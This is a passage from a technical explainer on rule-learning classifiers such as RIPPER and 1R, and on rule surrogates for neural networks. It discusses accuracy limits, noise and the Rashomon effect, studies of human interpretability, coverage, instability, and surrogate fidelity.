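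Weighted rules can express the same pattern with shorter conditions. For example, a robot could get 3 points for each attribute that has its first value and lose 2 for each pair of such attributes. The total is 6 − 2 = 4 with exactly two such attributes and at most 3 with any other number. This takes 21 rules instead of 15, but each has only one or two conditions and covers many more robots, so a program has more evidence for each rule.

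### When the class depends on a comparison

Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, with every combination equally likely. A case is positive if x₁ is greater than x₂, so on a graph the positives fill the triangle below the diagonal of a square. A linear model needs one comparison, x₁ − x₂ > 0. A rule can compare each variable only with a fixed number, so it covers a rectangle, and a set of rules has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

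If a rule with two conditions covers no negatives, it must have the form "x₁ at least a and x₂ at most b", with b no larger than a. The best choice is b = a. The smallest possible error with k such rules follows in four steps:

1. A rule with threshold a covers a positive case if a lies between x₂ and x₁.
2. The k thresholds divide the range from 0 to 1 into k + 1 gaps. The rules miss a positive case if x₁ and x₂ both fall in the same gap.
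3. For a gap of width w, the missed cases form a triangle with area w²/2.
4. The widths add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest when every gap has width 1/(k + 1).

error = (k + 1) × ½ × 1/(k + 1)² = 1/(2(k + 1))

One rule gives an error of 25%, nine rules give 5%, and 49 rules give 1%. Each further tenfold reduction in error takes about ten times as many rules. If the steps may cross the diagonal and cover some negatives, the error with k rules falls to 1/(4k + 2), but reaching 1% still takes 25 rules. Someone who suspects that a comparison matters, such as between income and debts, can add a column for the difference, and then one rule with one condition is enough.

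Each row of the balance data in the table gives a weight and a distance from the centre for both sides of a scale, all from 1 to 5. The scale tips towards the side where weight times distance is larger. Perreault and colleagues included this as a pattern that is easy to understand but that their rules cannot state briefly.

The hardest class is "balanced", which applies to 49 of the 625 possible combinations. Changing any one of the four numbers tips the scale, so a correct rule for this class can cover only one combination. Each combination also occurs only once in the data, so a correct rule learned from a training case never covers a test case. If the F1 averages the three classes equally, a program that never identifies this class correctly can score at most 66.7, just below XGBoost's 66.9.

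Twenty weighted rules would solve the problem exactly. Each rule tests whether one column has a particular value. If it does, the rule adds the logarithm of that value to a total for a left-side column, or subtracts it for a right-side column. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying, so the total is zero when the two sides' products are equal and the scale balances. RRL, which adds up its rules, did best on this table but was far from perfect.

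These results fit a rule of thumb from *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which recommends trees, rule lists and rule sets for fairly clean tables, especially those with categorical values and complex interactions between columns. It recommends additive models for numeric columns that interact at most in pairs.

### One column is often nearly enough

Short rules also do well on many tables with no known exact rule set. Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested rules that use a single column. His program, 1R, divides numeric columns into ranges, predicts the most common class for each value or range, and keeps the column with the fewest training errors. He compared 1R with a 1990 version of C4.5 on 16 tables, using 25 random splits of each.

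On average, 1R was 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4.5's decision trees. Much of that gap came from two tables. On the chess data above, 1R reached 67.6% and C4.5 reached 99.2%. On a table of soybean diseases, 1R reached 81.0% and C4.5 reached 97.5%. On the other 14 tables, the average gap was 3.1 points.

A small difference in accuracy can mean a large difference in the number of errors. On a table of thyroid patients, 1R reached 97.2% accuracy and C4.5 reached 99.1%, so 1R made about three times as many mistakes. There was little to learn from the breast cancer data, where always predicting the more common class is right 70.3% of the time, compared with 68.7% for 1R and 72.0% for C4.5.

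Holte suggested that the result might be specific to these tables. Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and their colleagues at Duke University later proposed a more general explanation based on noise, meaning outcomes that the columns don't fully determine. Whether a released prisoner reoffends, for instance, depends partly on whether he happens to find a job.

### How noise helps simple models

Suppose that chance reverses a share r of the outcomes, and that a model would be wrong about a share e of the cases without this noise. Some of its mistakes now turn out right and some of its correct predictions turn out wrong, so its measured error is

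e × (1 − r) + (1 − e) × r = r + e × (1 − 2r)

Ten rules for the diagonal boundary have an error of 4.5%, while the linear model has none. If random noise flips 30% of the outcomes, the rules' error becomes 31.8% and the linear model's 30%, so the gap shrinks to 1.8 points. On a test set of 1,000 cases, sampling alone typically moves an error rate of 30% by about 1.4 points, so a single test could easily miss the difference. With this much noise, getting within one point of the linear model takes 19 rules instead of 49, provided that the program can still find the right thresholds.

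Noise therefore leaves many different models with almost the same error. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The *Rashomon set* contains all models of a given type whose training error is within a chosen margin of the lowest.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, prove that a large Rashomon set of complex models must contain simple ones under two conditions. First, every complex model in the set must have a simple model whose outputs differ little from its own. Second, the measure of error must be smooth, so that a small change in the outputs changes the error only slightly. The larger the set, the more simple models it must contain.

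The result depends heavily on the closeness condition. For the diagonal boundary, no set of ten rules is very close to the linear model. Semenova, Rudin and Parr also say that most of their conditions are hard to check in practice.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain how noise could lead researchers to simple models:

1. Random outcomes make the loss on individual cases more variable.
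2. A model that fits the training data well is then more likely to do worse on new data.
3. The researcher notices this in cross-validation and switches to simpler models, such as shallower trees.
4. Among these simpler models, a larger share is close to the best, so an even simpler good one may exist.

The main proof for step 1 assumes that noise flips each label with the same probability, below one half, though the paper also covers some less uniform kinds of noise. Step 3 is an assumption about what researchers do. The proof for step 4 applies to complete decision trees on yes-or-no columns. It assumes that some columns are nearly useless and that every leaf of a near-best tree classifies clearly more training cases correctly than incorrectly.

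Experiments support several of the steps. On four tables, cross-validation chose shallower trees as the researchers added noise. On 19 tables, the share of near-best models fell as the models became more complex. In a third experiment, the researchers reversed up to 25% of the labels in 12 tables, and the number of near-best trees of depth four rose on average with the noise.

However, these counts compare each tree with the best tree of the same depth, so a table can have thousands of near-best small trees that are all worse than boosted trees or a neural network. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments, without tight theoretical bounds.

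The 2019 paper more directly compares logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines, using 38 UCI datasets. The researchers estimated the size of the Rashomon set by sampling 250,000 trees of depth seven for each cross-validation fold. Where the share of good trees was large, all five methods performed within about five points of each other. "Large" here means roughly one tree in 10³⁹, so good models can be numerous and still almost impossible to find by guessing.

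Five points is a generous margin, about the size of CART's deficit against boosted trees in the CC18 benchmark. The methods also sometimes performed alike when the share was small, so similar scores do not prove that the share is large. Still, the result suggests a quick check, which is to run several standard methods on a table and, if they score about the same, look for a simple model that does too.

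### Does interpretability have to cost accuracy?

In their 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues write that there is "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability". One of their arguments is that readable models help people find mistakes in the data. Rudin (2025) gives an example in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* from her work predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression. But power engineers could discuss the logistic regression models with her team, and their comments helped the team correct the data and improve accuracy. A benchmark with fixed datasets can't measure this benefit.

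*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) argues that most methods perform about equally well on fixed tables of data. One example uses data from the credit-scoring company FICO, where the task is to predict who will fail to repay a loan. Boosted trees classified 72.3% of applicants correctly, and an eight-layer neural network 72.2%. A tree with only seven leaves, which GOSDT's exact search found in 8.1 seconds, reached about 72%. Each leaf corresponds to a short rule, so seven short rules were enough for this very noisy problem.

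Rudin's 2025 article limits the general claim to noisy outcomes, and counts additive models and optimised trees as simple if they fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. The 2021 survey accepts that making a model extremely small almost always makes it less accurate. The general claim can therefore be true even if RIPPER is much less accurate than boosted trees.

The benchmarks support Rudin's case for interpretable models better for additive models than for rule lists. On CC18, EBM was within about a point of boosted trees, while RIPPER was 12 points behind. Even the smaller gap matters to some critics, and *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* concludes that no explainable method matches the best boosted trees. Rudin also writes that complex neural networks have made no progress on many noisy problems because they can't. That is hard to maintain now that tabular foundation models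 win most of their comparisons with boosted trees on TabArena, although win rates don't show how large the improvements are.

Another objection is that finding the simple model can take a lot of computation. Finding the best rule list, decision tree or small model of several other kinds is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all large problems. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues report that programs can list all the near-best small trees within minutes for most tables of reasonable size. But on the large census table, exact search for a rule set did worse than RIPPER after two hours unless it started from RIPPER's rules.

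A greedy learner can miss a good short rule set even when one exists. Rudin makes this point about decision trees. Breiman gave trees a B for prediction based on his own program, CART, but a better tree may exist that CART cannot find. A common cause, as in the exclusive-or example, is that programs discard columns that matter only in combination with others. *The development of Holte's 1R Classifier* (Nevill-Manning, Holmes and Witten, 1995) extends 1R to deal with this problem.

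RIPPER also searches greedily and can miss a good short rule set, so a low score doesn't prove that a table has none. The tree in the FICO example came from a search for the optimum, and the comparison includes no greedily grown tree, so the example is not evidence for RIPPER.

### Small samples and rare classes

The right amount of complexity also depends on the amount of data. In the diagonal example, an error of 1% requires 49 rules, but a table with 100 cases has only about 50 positives, or roughly one per rule. No program could place so many thresholds reliably with so few cases. With 100,000 cases, a program could, and a model limited to ten rules would be less accurate.

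*What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* reports a similar pattern across its 80 tables. Among 20 methods, logistic regression had an average rank of 5.7 on tables with up to 1,000 rows, but worse than 8.8 on larger ones. FLARE's average rank was 4.8 on the small tables and between 6.1 and 6.8 on the larger ones. Simple models thus tend to do relatively well on small tables, but this is not necessarily true of RIPPER, which did relatively badly on Cohen's smallest tables.

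A rare class reduces the useful sample further. If 12 of 1,000 patients have a disease, RIPPER grows its first rule from about eight of them and prunes it on the other four. So few cases can be enough if one combination of symptoms identifies the disease.

The situation is worse if the class is both rare and noisy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients will have a stroke, and the group at highest risk contains 100 patients, 20 of whom will have one. A rule that predicts a stroke for this group is wrong 80% of the time. Predicting "no stroke" for everyone makes the fewest errors, so an empty rule set is the best by that measure, even though it doesn't identify the patients at higher risk. SLIPPER and CORELS apparently produced this result on the stroke data in the study by Kumar and colleagues.

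FLARE weights each class in inverse proportion to its frequency, so each stroke counts 19 times as much as each patient without one. In the high-risk group, the 20 strokes count for 380 and the other 80 patients for 80, so a rule that predicts stroke for the whole group has a lower weighted error than one that predicts no strokes. The rule also raises four false alarms for every stroke it finds.

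### Many weak attributes, images and text

Some classes depend on many columns that are each only weakly predictive. Suppose a patient has a disease if at least eight of 15 symptoms are present, and each symptom is present half the time, independently of the others. A rule based on one symptom is right only 60% of the time. An exact rule set needs a separate rule for every group of eight symptoms, which makes 6,435 rules. If a rule left out one of its eight conditions, it would also cover patients with only seven symptoms. A scoring system can represent the same class with one point per symptom and a threshold of eight.

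Images are even harder for short rule sets, because a single pixel means almost nothing on its own. If a chair moves slightly to the left, nearly every pixel may change, so rules about pixels would need new conditions for each position. Noise in the outcomes can let simple rules match complex models, but that doesn't help here because, as Rudin points out, a picture of a chair always shows a chair. Text is easier because words mean something on their own, and rules about words can work well if the program chooses good ones.

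Rules can still classify images if a neural network first turns the pixels into meaningful attributes. In one experiment in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, a network estimated 112 attributes of birds in photographs. Other programs then used these estimates to choose among 200 species. The study did the same for skin lesions, with 12 attributes and five groups of diagnoses. These are the macro-F1 scores:

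| Program for the second step | How it decides | Birds | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | adds up weighted rules | 43.9 | 45.4 |
| Logistic regression | adds up weighted attributes | 43.6 | 36.5 |
| RRL | adds up weighted rules | 28.5 | 28.1 |
| NeuRules | rule list | 23.0 | 26.2 |
| RL-Net | rule list | 3.8 | 26.3 |

Both rule lists scored far below FLARE and logistic regression on the bird images, as one would expect if identifying a species depends on many small clues. But RRL, which also adds up its rules, did only a little better than NeuRules, so the form of the model doesn't fully explain the gap. Some of these programs also perform poorly with hundreds of classes, which probably explains RL-Net's score of 3.8. The study did not test RIPPER on these images.

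## Whether people can read and use the rules

People who accept lower accuracy from a rule list usually do so because they want to read it. A single rule is easy to read, but a list takes more work than reading each rule separately, because each rule applies only to cases that the rules above it didn't cover.

### The hidden conditions in an ordered list

Suppose RIPPER learned this list from the records of a clinic:

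1. If fever = yes and rash = yes, then disease A.
2. If cough = yes and smoker = yes, then disease B.
3. If thirst = yes and age is at least 50, then disease C.
4. Otherwise, healthy.

Line 3 applies only to patients who failed lines 1 and 2. A patient fails line 1 by having no fever or no rash, and fails line 2 by having no cough or not smoking. To state line 3 on its own, one therefore needs four statements, such as "thirst, at least 50, no rash and no cough". The same rewriting for the whole list gives:

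| Prediction | Conditions in the list | Stand-alone statements | Conditions in those statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease A | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Disease B | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Disease C | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Healthy | 0 | 8 | 24 |
| Total | 6 | 15 | 48 |

The description of the default class grows most when written out in full, because the list contains no conditions for it. With ten rules of three conditions each, that description could take up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, statements.

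An explanation of a single prediction is much shorter. *No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) gives a method that a person can follow by hand. The explanation combines all the conditions of the rule that applied with one failed condition from each earlier rule that predicts a different class. For a patient with disease C, it might be "thirst, at least 50, no rash, no cough". For a healthy patient, one failed condition from each of the three rules is enough.

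The resulting explanation is correct but often too long. In one of their examples, a case matches the second rule of a list, "if x₂, x₄ and x₆ are true, then class 0". The first rule gives class 1 whenever x₁ and x₃ are both true, so the explanation also needs "x₃ is false". With that condition added, x₂ is unnecessary, because a later rule would still give class 0 if x₂ were false. Few people would notice this by reading the list. When Marques-Silva and Ignatiev applied their recipe to lists learned by CN2, about half of the conditions in an average explanation were unnecessary on some data sets. A program could find the unnecessary ones in a fraction of a second.

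With two classes, the problem affects only the default class, and anyone who matches a rule has a complete reason for their classification. If a bank's rules describe the applicants it accepts, the bank can tell an accepted applicant which rule she met, but it can tell a rejected applicant only that she met none.

Unordered rules for several classes avoid the hidden conditions but can contradict each other. In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) show that a rule is a sufficient reason on its own if no rule for another class can apply to the same case. They found that about 50% of the pairs of rules with different classes overlapped in rule sets from Orange, a free data-mining program, and 99% in those from Boomer, which deliberately uses overlapping rules and adds up their predictions. A pair counts as overlapping if any possible case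 would satisfy both rules, so conflicts among real cases may be much rarer.

### When the reader has to add

With weighted rules, the reader has to add up the weights of all the rules that apply instead of stopping at the first one. Suppose a model adds 0.5 for "age at least 40", adds 0.3 for "age at least 60" and subtracts 0.2 for "age at least 50 and smoker". A 65-year-old smoker meets all three conditions and gets 0.6. Each rule is clear on its own, but the reader has to combine them to see how age affects the score.

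*Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) reports that both patterns in this example, nested thresholds and overlapping rules with opposite signs, recur in models from RuleFit, FIGS and SIRUS, another program that combines short rules. The study calls this an operational problem rather than a mathematical error, because the sums are right but take a lot of mental work to trace.

When a model has hundreds of rules, even the few that apply to a single case can be too much for people to interpret easily. Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, worked with 207 rules that predict arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. The rules average 3.5 conditions each, and several can apply to one patient. The researchers showed 29 people the predictions for four patient profiles in three forms: the rules that applied, a list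 of contributing factors with percentages, and a radar chart of the same factors. Participants rated the rules significantly lower than either alternative for both interpretability and usefulness. AI experts' ratings did not differ significantly from other participants'.

The rule format may not have been at fault, because the list and the chart also grouped 79 technical attributes into 29 clinical factors, which may have helped more than dropping the rules did. Ratings also don't measure whether anyone understood the prediction. *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* reports that participants preferred decision trees to probabilities and to "what if" explanations, but cautions that the study measured only preference.

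### What people get right

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) separates several meanings of "interpretable". One model is more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. It is more *justifiable* if it conflicts less with what they already know, and more *plausible* if they are more likely to accept it. A rule that predicts rising temperatures on odd-numbered days is comprehensible, but it is neither justifiable nor plausible.

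Size affects how well people understand a model. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) tested decision tables, trees and rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that the study linked larger models to less accurate answers, longer answer times and lower confidence, though the link was weaker in parts of the study. Whether the rules are ordered also matters. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016) in which people interpreted unordered if-then rules more accurately and efficiently than if-then-else lists. The two formats came from different learning programs, so the rules probably differed in more than their order. Layout seems to affect mainly speed. In *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) found that some design choices strongly affected how efficiently people read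 rules but hardly affected their accuracy.

In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) report a larger recent experiment in which 340 people saw explanations of a neural network that classified wines or mushrooms by six attributes. Some participants saw rules as a decision tree with two or three levels, some saw the weights of a linear model, and some saw a mixture. They predicted the network's answer in half of the experiment, and in the other half they changed one attribute to make the network change its answer. They had the explanation on the screen in some trials and relied on memory in others.

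The table shows the three comparisons in which rules and weights differed clearly:

| Task | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the answer for mushrooms, explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict the answer for wine, from memory | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Change the answer for wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Guessing would give 50% on the prediction tasks. Both kinds of explanation agreed with the network in 90% of cases, so even someone who followed them perfectly would have scored 90%.

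When people could no longer see the rules, their accuracy fell to 63.9% on both data sets, while people who had seen weights did about equally well from memory. This suggests that anyone who has to apply RIPPER's thresholds should have them on paper. Whether rules or weights worked better also depended on the data, since wine quality follows a roughly linear pattern and the mushroom data do not.

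The low scores for changing an answer are weaker evidence against rules, because the tree only approximated the network. Crossing a threshold in the tree didn't always change the network's answer. A rule list that makes the decisions itself doesn't have this mismatch. The results also cover only people who could already read the explanations, since Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 who failed a simple comprehension check.

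People can predict a model's answers without knowing its rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people learned to predict an AI system's classification of time series and then described the rule behind it. Among participants given fully correct explanations, 23 predicted at least 80% of the answers, but only 12 of them stated the rule correctly. Nine stated a wrong rule, and two saw no pattern. Conversely, in a group given explanations that were 85% correct, 17 people stated the rule, but 9 of them predicted less than 80% of the answers. Time series are less familiar than a table of patients, and people may find a rule hard to put into words, so the gap could be smaller for RIPPER's rules. Still, a test of whether staff understand a rule list should have them both apply it and explain it.

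### Shorter rules are not always more convincing

RIPPER's description length favours short rules, and Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people do too. They showed online workers pairs of rules, one short and one long, mostly with similar precision and coverage, and asked which was more plausible. In one pair, both rules classified a mushroom as edible, the short one by its anise smell and the long one by four features of its gills, stalk, ring and spores.

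They collected 1,002 judgements on 158 pairs of rules and measured how preference changed with length, on a scale from −1 (people always favour the shorter rule) to 1 (always the longer). The result was 0.37 for mushrooms, 0.20 for the quality of life in cities, and close to zero for traffic accidents and films. People did not find shorter rules significantly more plausible on any of the four topics.

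Part of the preference for long rules came from misreading "and". In "he invited friends and colleagues", the word widens the group, but each "and" in a rule narrows the set of cases the rule covers. The researchers repeated the test for cities and mushrooms with workers who had passed extra questions on this point. The preference disappeared for cities (−0.03) and shrank to 0.28 for mushrooms. On the mushroom task, 44% of workers failed the entry quiz when it included these questions, compared with 13% when it didn't.

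A further test added each rule's record to the film pairs. One rule was correct for 518 of 995 films (52%) and another for 29 of 55 (53%). People favoured rules with higher precision (0.24), but the number of films it was based on made no significant difference. Readers may therefore trust a rule too much when its precision is based on only a few cases. Printing Weka's corrected precision beside each rule could help, because the correction lowers the figure for such rules.

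These workers were, by design, not experts in the subjects. An earlier study suggests that familiarity can change the result. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) had 100 students compare models from several programs, including JRip. The students found larger models easier to understand on data about labour agreements, which they were expected to know something about, and smaller ones easier on data about contact lenses. In an even earlier study by Kononenko (1993), medical experts rejected a program's rules as too short. An expert who knows five signs of a disease may distrust a rule that mentions only one, even if adding the other four would not make it more accurate.

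### How many cases get a reason

A rule set can be short and easy to read and still say nothing about most cases. Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, measured this on 12 data sets. Their *coverage* is the share of test cases that match at least one rule, without counting the default. These are the averages:

| Program | Accuracy | Coverage | Conditions in the longest rule | Number of rules |
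|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRA | 85% | 97% | 4 | 7 |
| GDY | 84% | 91% | 4 | 7 |
| IDS | 82% | 35% | 4 | 8 |
| RIPPER | 80% | 31% | 5 | 7 |
| DefragTrees | 76% | 90% | 10 | 6 |

RIPPER produces about as few rules as the best programs, and its rules are about as short, but on average 69% of cases match none of its rules. On a table of students' results, 94% matched none. IDS, a program by Lakkaraju and colleagues that produces unordered rule sets, has almost the same problem.

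Low coverage is partly deliberate. In the earlier example with 90 positives and 210 negatives, a perfect rule set for the positive class would cover only 30% of the cases, and RIPPER's two rules covered 26%. Coverage should therefore be compared with the size of the class the rules describe. There is still a drawback, which is that the default gives the same answer for patients who are clearly healthy and for patients who are unlike anyone in the training data or have missing values.

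GRA and GDY, Antony and colleagues' programs, also produce rules for the common class. GRA starts with candidate rules from boosted trees and keeps those that are accurate and short enough. It repeatedly picks the rule that covers the most cases and discards candidates that overlap with it too much. A patient who matches a rule for "healthy" then gets a reason for that classification, and one who matches no rule stands out. But a case can match rules for different classes, and the user then has to decide which rule to apply.

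The comparison may understate RIPPER's accuracy, since the researchers used the Python package wittgenstein and allowed at most ten rules. High coverage also isn't enough by itself, because a single rule that applies to everyone has 100% coverage and explains nothing.

### The same data, different rules

RIPPER might have produced a different rule from the same table with another random split, but readers naturally take the rule they see as a finding about the world.

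Suppose that "age at least 60" and "retired = yes" cover the same negatives and nearly the same positives in the table with 90 positives. Twelve positives are at least 60 but not retired, and ten are retired but younger. The age condition therefore has a slightly higher gain on the full table. But the growing set contains only about two thirds of the cases, and a short calculation shows that "retired" covers more positives there in about one split in five. RIPPER then starts with "retired" and chooses all the later conditions to fit it. Correcting two labels can have the same effect, because if two of the twelve turn out to be negatives, "retired" has the higher gain even on the full table.

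The two lists would be almost equally accurate because they cover nearly the same people, but readers would conclude from one that age matters and from the other that retirement does. An attribute's absence from the rules is therefore no evidence that it is irrelevant. To learn from the rules, a researcher should run RIPPER with many seeds and on resampled rows, and count how often each condition appears. Comparing which cases the lists cover also helps, since differently worded lists may describe the same group.

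Even a pattern that many programs find can come from the way the data were prepared. In *Extracting Knowledge from Machine Learning Models to Diagnose Breast Cancer*, Martínez-Ramírez, Carmona and colleagues (2025) trained JRip and five other programs to recognise breast cancer from blood measurements. JRip was 98.8% accurate, and all six programs, including one that uses a single column, scored between 98.2% and 99.4%. Most of the models used the hormone oxytocin, which the study presents as a key marker.

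But the researchers had filled in missing values with the average for the woman's class, cancer or healthy. If several healthy women had no oxytocin measurement, they all received the same number, and a rule could classify them by that number. A hospital can't fill in values this way for a new patient, because it doesn't yet know her class. The high accuracy may therefore reflect the filled-in values as well as the biology.

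Even with clean data, an accurate rule about a hormone would not establish that the hormone contributes to cancer. The cancer could instead change the hormone level, or the treatment could, since 115 of the 198 patients recruited gave blood after chemotherapy. In all three cases, changing the hormone value in the table changes the prediction, but changing the patient's hormone level could affect the cancer only if the hormone contributes to it.

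## Rules as parts of neural systems

A system can combine rules with a neural network. Rules can imitate a trained network, describe single units inside it, or make the final decision from what it detects in an image. The rules explain something different in each role and can fail in different ways.

### Training rules on a network's answers

A researcher can imitate a network with rules by replacing the class column of a table with the network's predictions and running a rule learner on the result. The rules are a *surrogate*, a simple model fitted to the outputs of a complex one to explain it. Their *fidelity* is the share of cases where their predictions match the network's. The researcher can also generate extra rows and label them with the network, which might help RIPPER on small tables.

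High fidelity doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose a network sorts 1,000 cases into two classes and gets 900 right. A surrogate with 92% fidelity disagrees with the network on 80 of the 1,000. The surrogate's accuracy is 82% if the network was right about all 80, and 98% if the network was wrong about all 80. If the network was right about 90% of the 80, the same rate as overall, the surrogate's accuracy is 83.6%.

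A surrogate can also have high fidelity while explaining nothing. If a network flags 50 of 1,000 patients as ill, a surrogate that labels every patient healthy has 95% fidelity but does not explain any of the 50 flags.

*CORTEX* (Kopanja, Savić and Longo, 2025) guards against this by penalizing mistakes on rare classes more heavily. It grows a decision tree and turns its branches into rules. With 50 patients in one class and 950 in the other, the penalty is 20 for missing one of the 50 and about 1.05 for a false alarm.

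CORTEX was used to imitate neural networks on eight public tables. For networks with two hidden layers, average fidelity (the share of cases in which the rules gave the same answer as the network) ranged from 84% to almost 100%, with 10 to 53 rules. On a table of credit applicants, 12 rules had a fidelity of 87.5%. The network was right about 73.9% of the applicants and the rules about 69.5%. On another table, which sorts shellfish into 29 classes, the rules had a fidelity of 84%, but the network was right only 27% of the time.

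Fidelity on new cases is probably lower than these figures. An ordinary decision tree in the same comparison agreed with the network on every case in all eight tables, which suggests that Kopanja and colleagues scored the surrogates on the same rows they used to fit them.

### Following the calculation layer by layer

CORTEX uses only the network's inputs and answers. Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, also use the calculation in between. A network passes its inputs through hidden layers of nodes, each of which outputs a number. Their program works backwards from the class:

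1. It records the outputs of the last hidden layer for every training example. C5.0, a successor to C4.5, then learns rules that predict the class from these numbers.
2. Each condition in these rules, such as "node 0 is at most −0.37", becomes a new yes-or-no target. C5.0 learns rules that predict it from the layer below.
3. The program repeats this until the conditions refer to the inputs.

One example is a small network that computes exclusive-or. It outputs 0 when a certain node in the second hidden layer is at most −0.37. This happens when a node in the first hidden layer is either at most 0.22, which means that both inputs are 0, or above 0.75, which means that both are 1. A greedy learner has trouble finding this pattern directly from the inputs, but the hidden nodes divide the problem into steps it can manage.

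Trieu and Son tested the program on two artificial problems with ten numeric columns, each rounded to 0 or 1 to determine the class. The table gives the range over five network designs:

| Problem | Networks | Extracted rules | Decision tree learned from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of two columns | 95.1–96.3% | 92.6–94.0% | 84.4% |
| Exclusive-or of three columns | 90.3–92.3% | 80.7–83.4% | 52.3% |

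On the harder problem, the extracted rules were about 30 points more accurate than the tree, so a network can help find patterns that direct greedy search misses. But the rules were 8 to 10 points less accurate than the networks.

Trieu and Son define fidelity as the rules' accuracy divided by the network's, which doesn't measure how often the two agree. In one design for the harder problem, the network was 91.9% accurate and the rules 83.4%, giving a fidelity of 91%. Depending on how much their mistakes overlap, the two could agree on 75% to 92% of cases.

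The extracted program grows in proportion to the network, so it can be too long to read. It can still show which nodes matter. For example, few of the 128 hidden nodes in one network appeared to have much influence, and a new network with ten hidden nodes was just as accurate.

### The right answer for the wrong reason

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against relying on surrogates for decisions such as bail or medical treatment. She points out that if a surrogate always agreed with the network, nobody would need the network. A surrogate must therefore disagree with it in some cases, and one with 90% fidelity disagrees in one case in ten. In her view, people can't trust such explanations, so they can't trust the network either.

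Anyone who can run both models can partly solve this by comparing their predictions for a particular person and discarding the explanation if they differ. Even if the predictions match, the reasons for them may differ, which is the harder problem.

Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a surrogate could reproduce many of the predictions with a rule about race. A defendant who received that rule as an explanation would wrongly think the model had used race.

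Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake about COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. According to Rudin, COMPAS may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. She suggests calling models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

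RIPPER would have the same problem if used as a surrogate. When two conditions cover nearly the same people, as age and retirement do in the earlier example, it may choose the one based on a column the network ignores.

A surrogate can still help when the network can't be replaced, for example because another company owns it. An auditor can use the surrogate to see roughly which groups get which answers and to decide what to test. If a rule includes retirement and the network has that column as an input, the auditor can change only that value and see whether the network's answer changes. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes decisions might require a black box, but writes that she has not yet encountered such a decision.

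### When the surrogate beats the network

Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, produced surrogate rule sets that were sometimes more accurate than the network they imitated. They used a *genetic algorithm*, a search modelled on evolution. The algorithm starts with 100 rule sets and favours those that agree most often with the network. It combines and randomly changes these to produce the next generation, and repeats the process for 200 generations.

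They tested the program on three medical tables. For each table, they trained a small network on patients whose values lay in the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the range, and kept the patients with extreme values for a separate test. They also evolved rules directly from the recorded diagnoses. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three ranges:

| Patients | Data | Network | Rules from the network | Rules from the data |
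|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar range | Breast cancer | 96.8% | 92.8% | 91.3% |
| Familiar range | Heart disease | 89.0% | 88.7% | 88.6% |
| Familiar range | Diabetes | 73.4% | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| Extreme values | Breast cancer | 87.8% | 92.7% | 90.9% |
| Extreme values | Heart disease | 74.7% | 84.3% | 83.0% |
| Extreme values | Diabetes | 70.2% | 70.5% | 69.1% |

On patients within the training range, the network did better than its rule-based surrogate in eight of nine comparisons, by two points on average. On patients with extreme values, the surrogate did better in seven of nine, by five points on average. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the rules capture general patterns, while the network also fits details that don't hold outside its training range. However, they trained the network with standard settings, and a network tuned to avoid overfitting might have lost less accuracy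 on the extreme cases.

When the rules are more accurate than the network, they describe it less faithfully. In one of the breast cancer tests, the rules classified 90.9% of the extreme cases correctly and the network 75.9%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 15% of these cases. Someone who used the rules to learn how the network treats such patients would often get the wrong answer.

Rewarding shorter rule sets reduced the average number of conditions from about 100 to 6, with almost no change in average accuracy. Kodavanti and colleagues also tried to imitate the network without its training data, by generating random patients and using the network to classify them. This lowered the rules' average accuracy in the familiar range from 84.4% to 80.6%. Random patients can have combinations of values that real patients rarely have, and the network classifies them less reliably.

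These results may not apply to RIPPER, which the study did not test. Unlike RIPPER, NeuroRule evolves whole rule sets, combines its rules by voting, and allows conditions that compare two columns.

### Rules for single neurons

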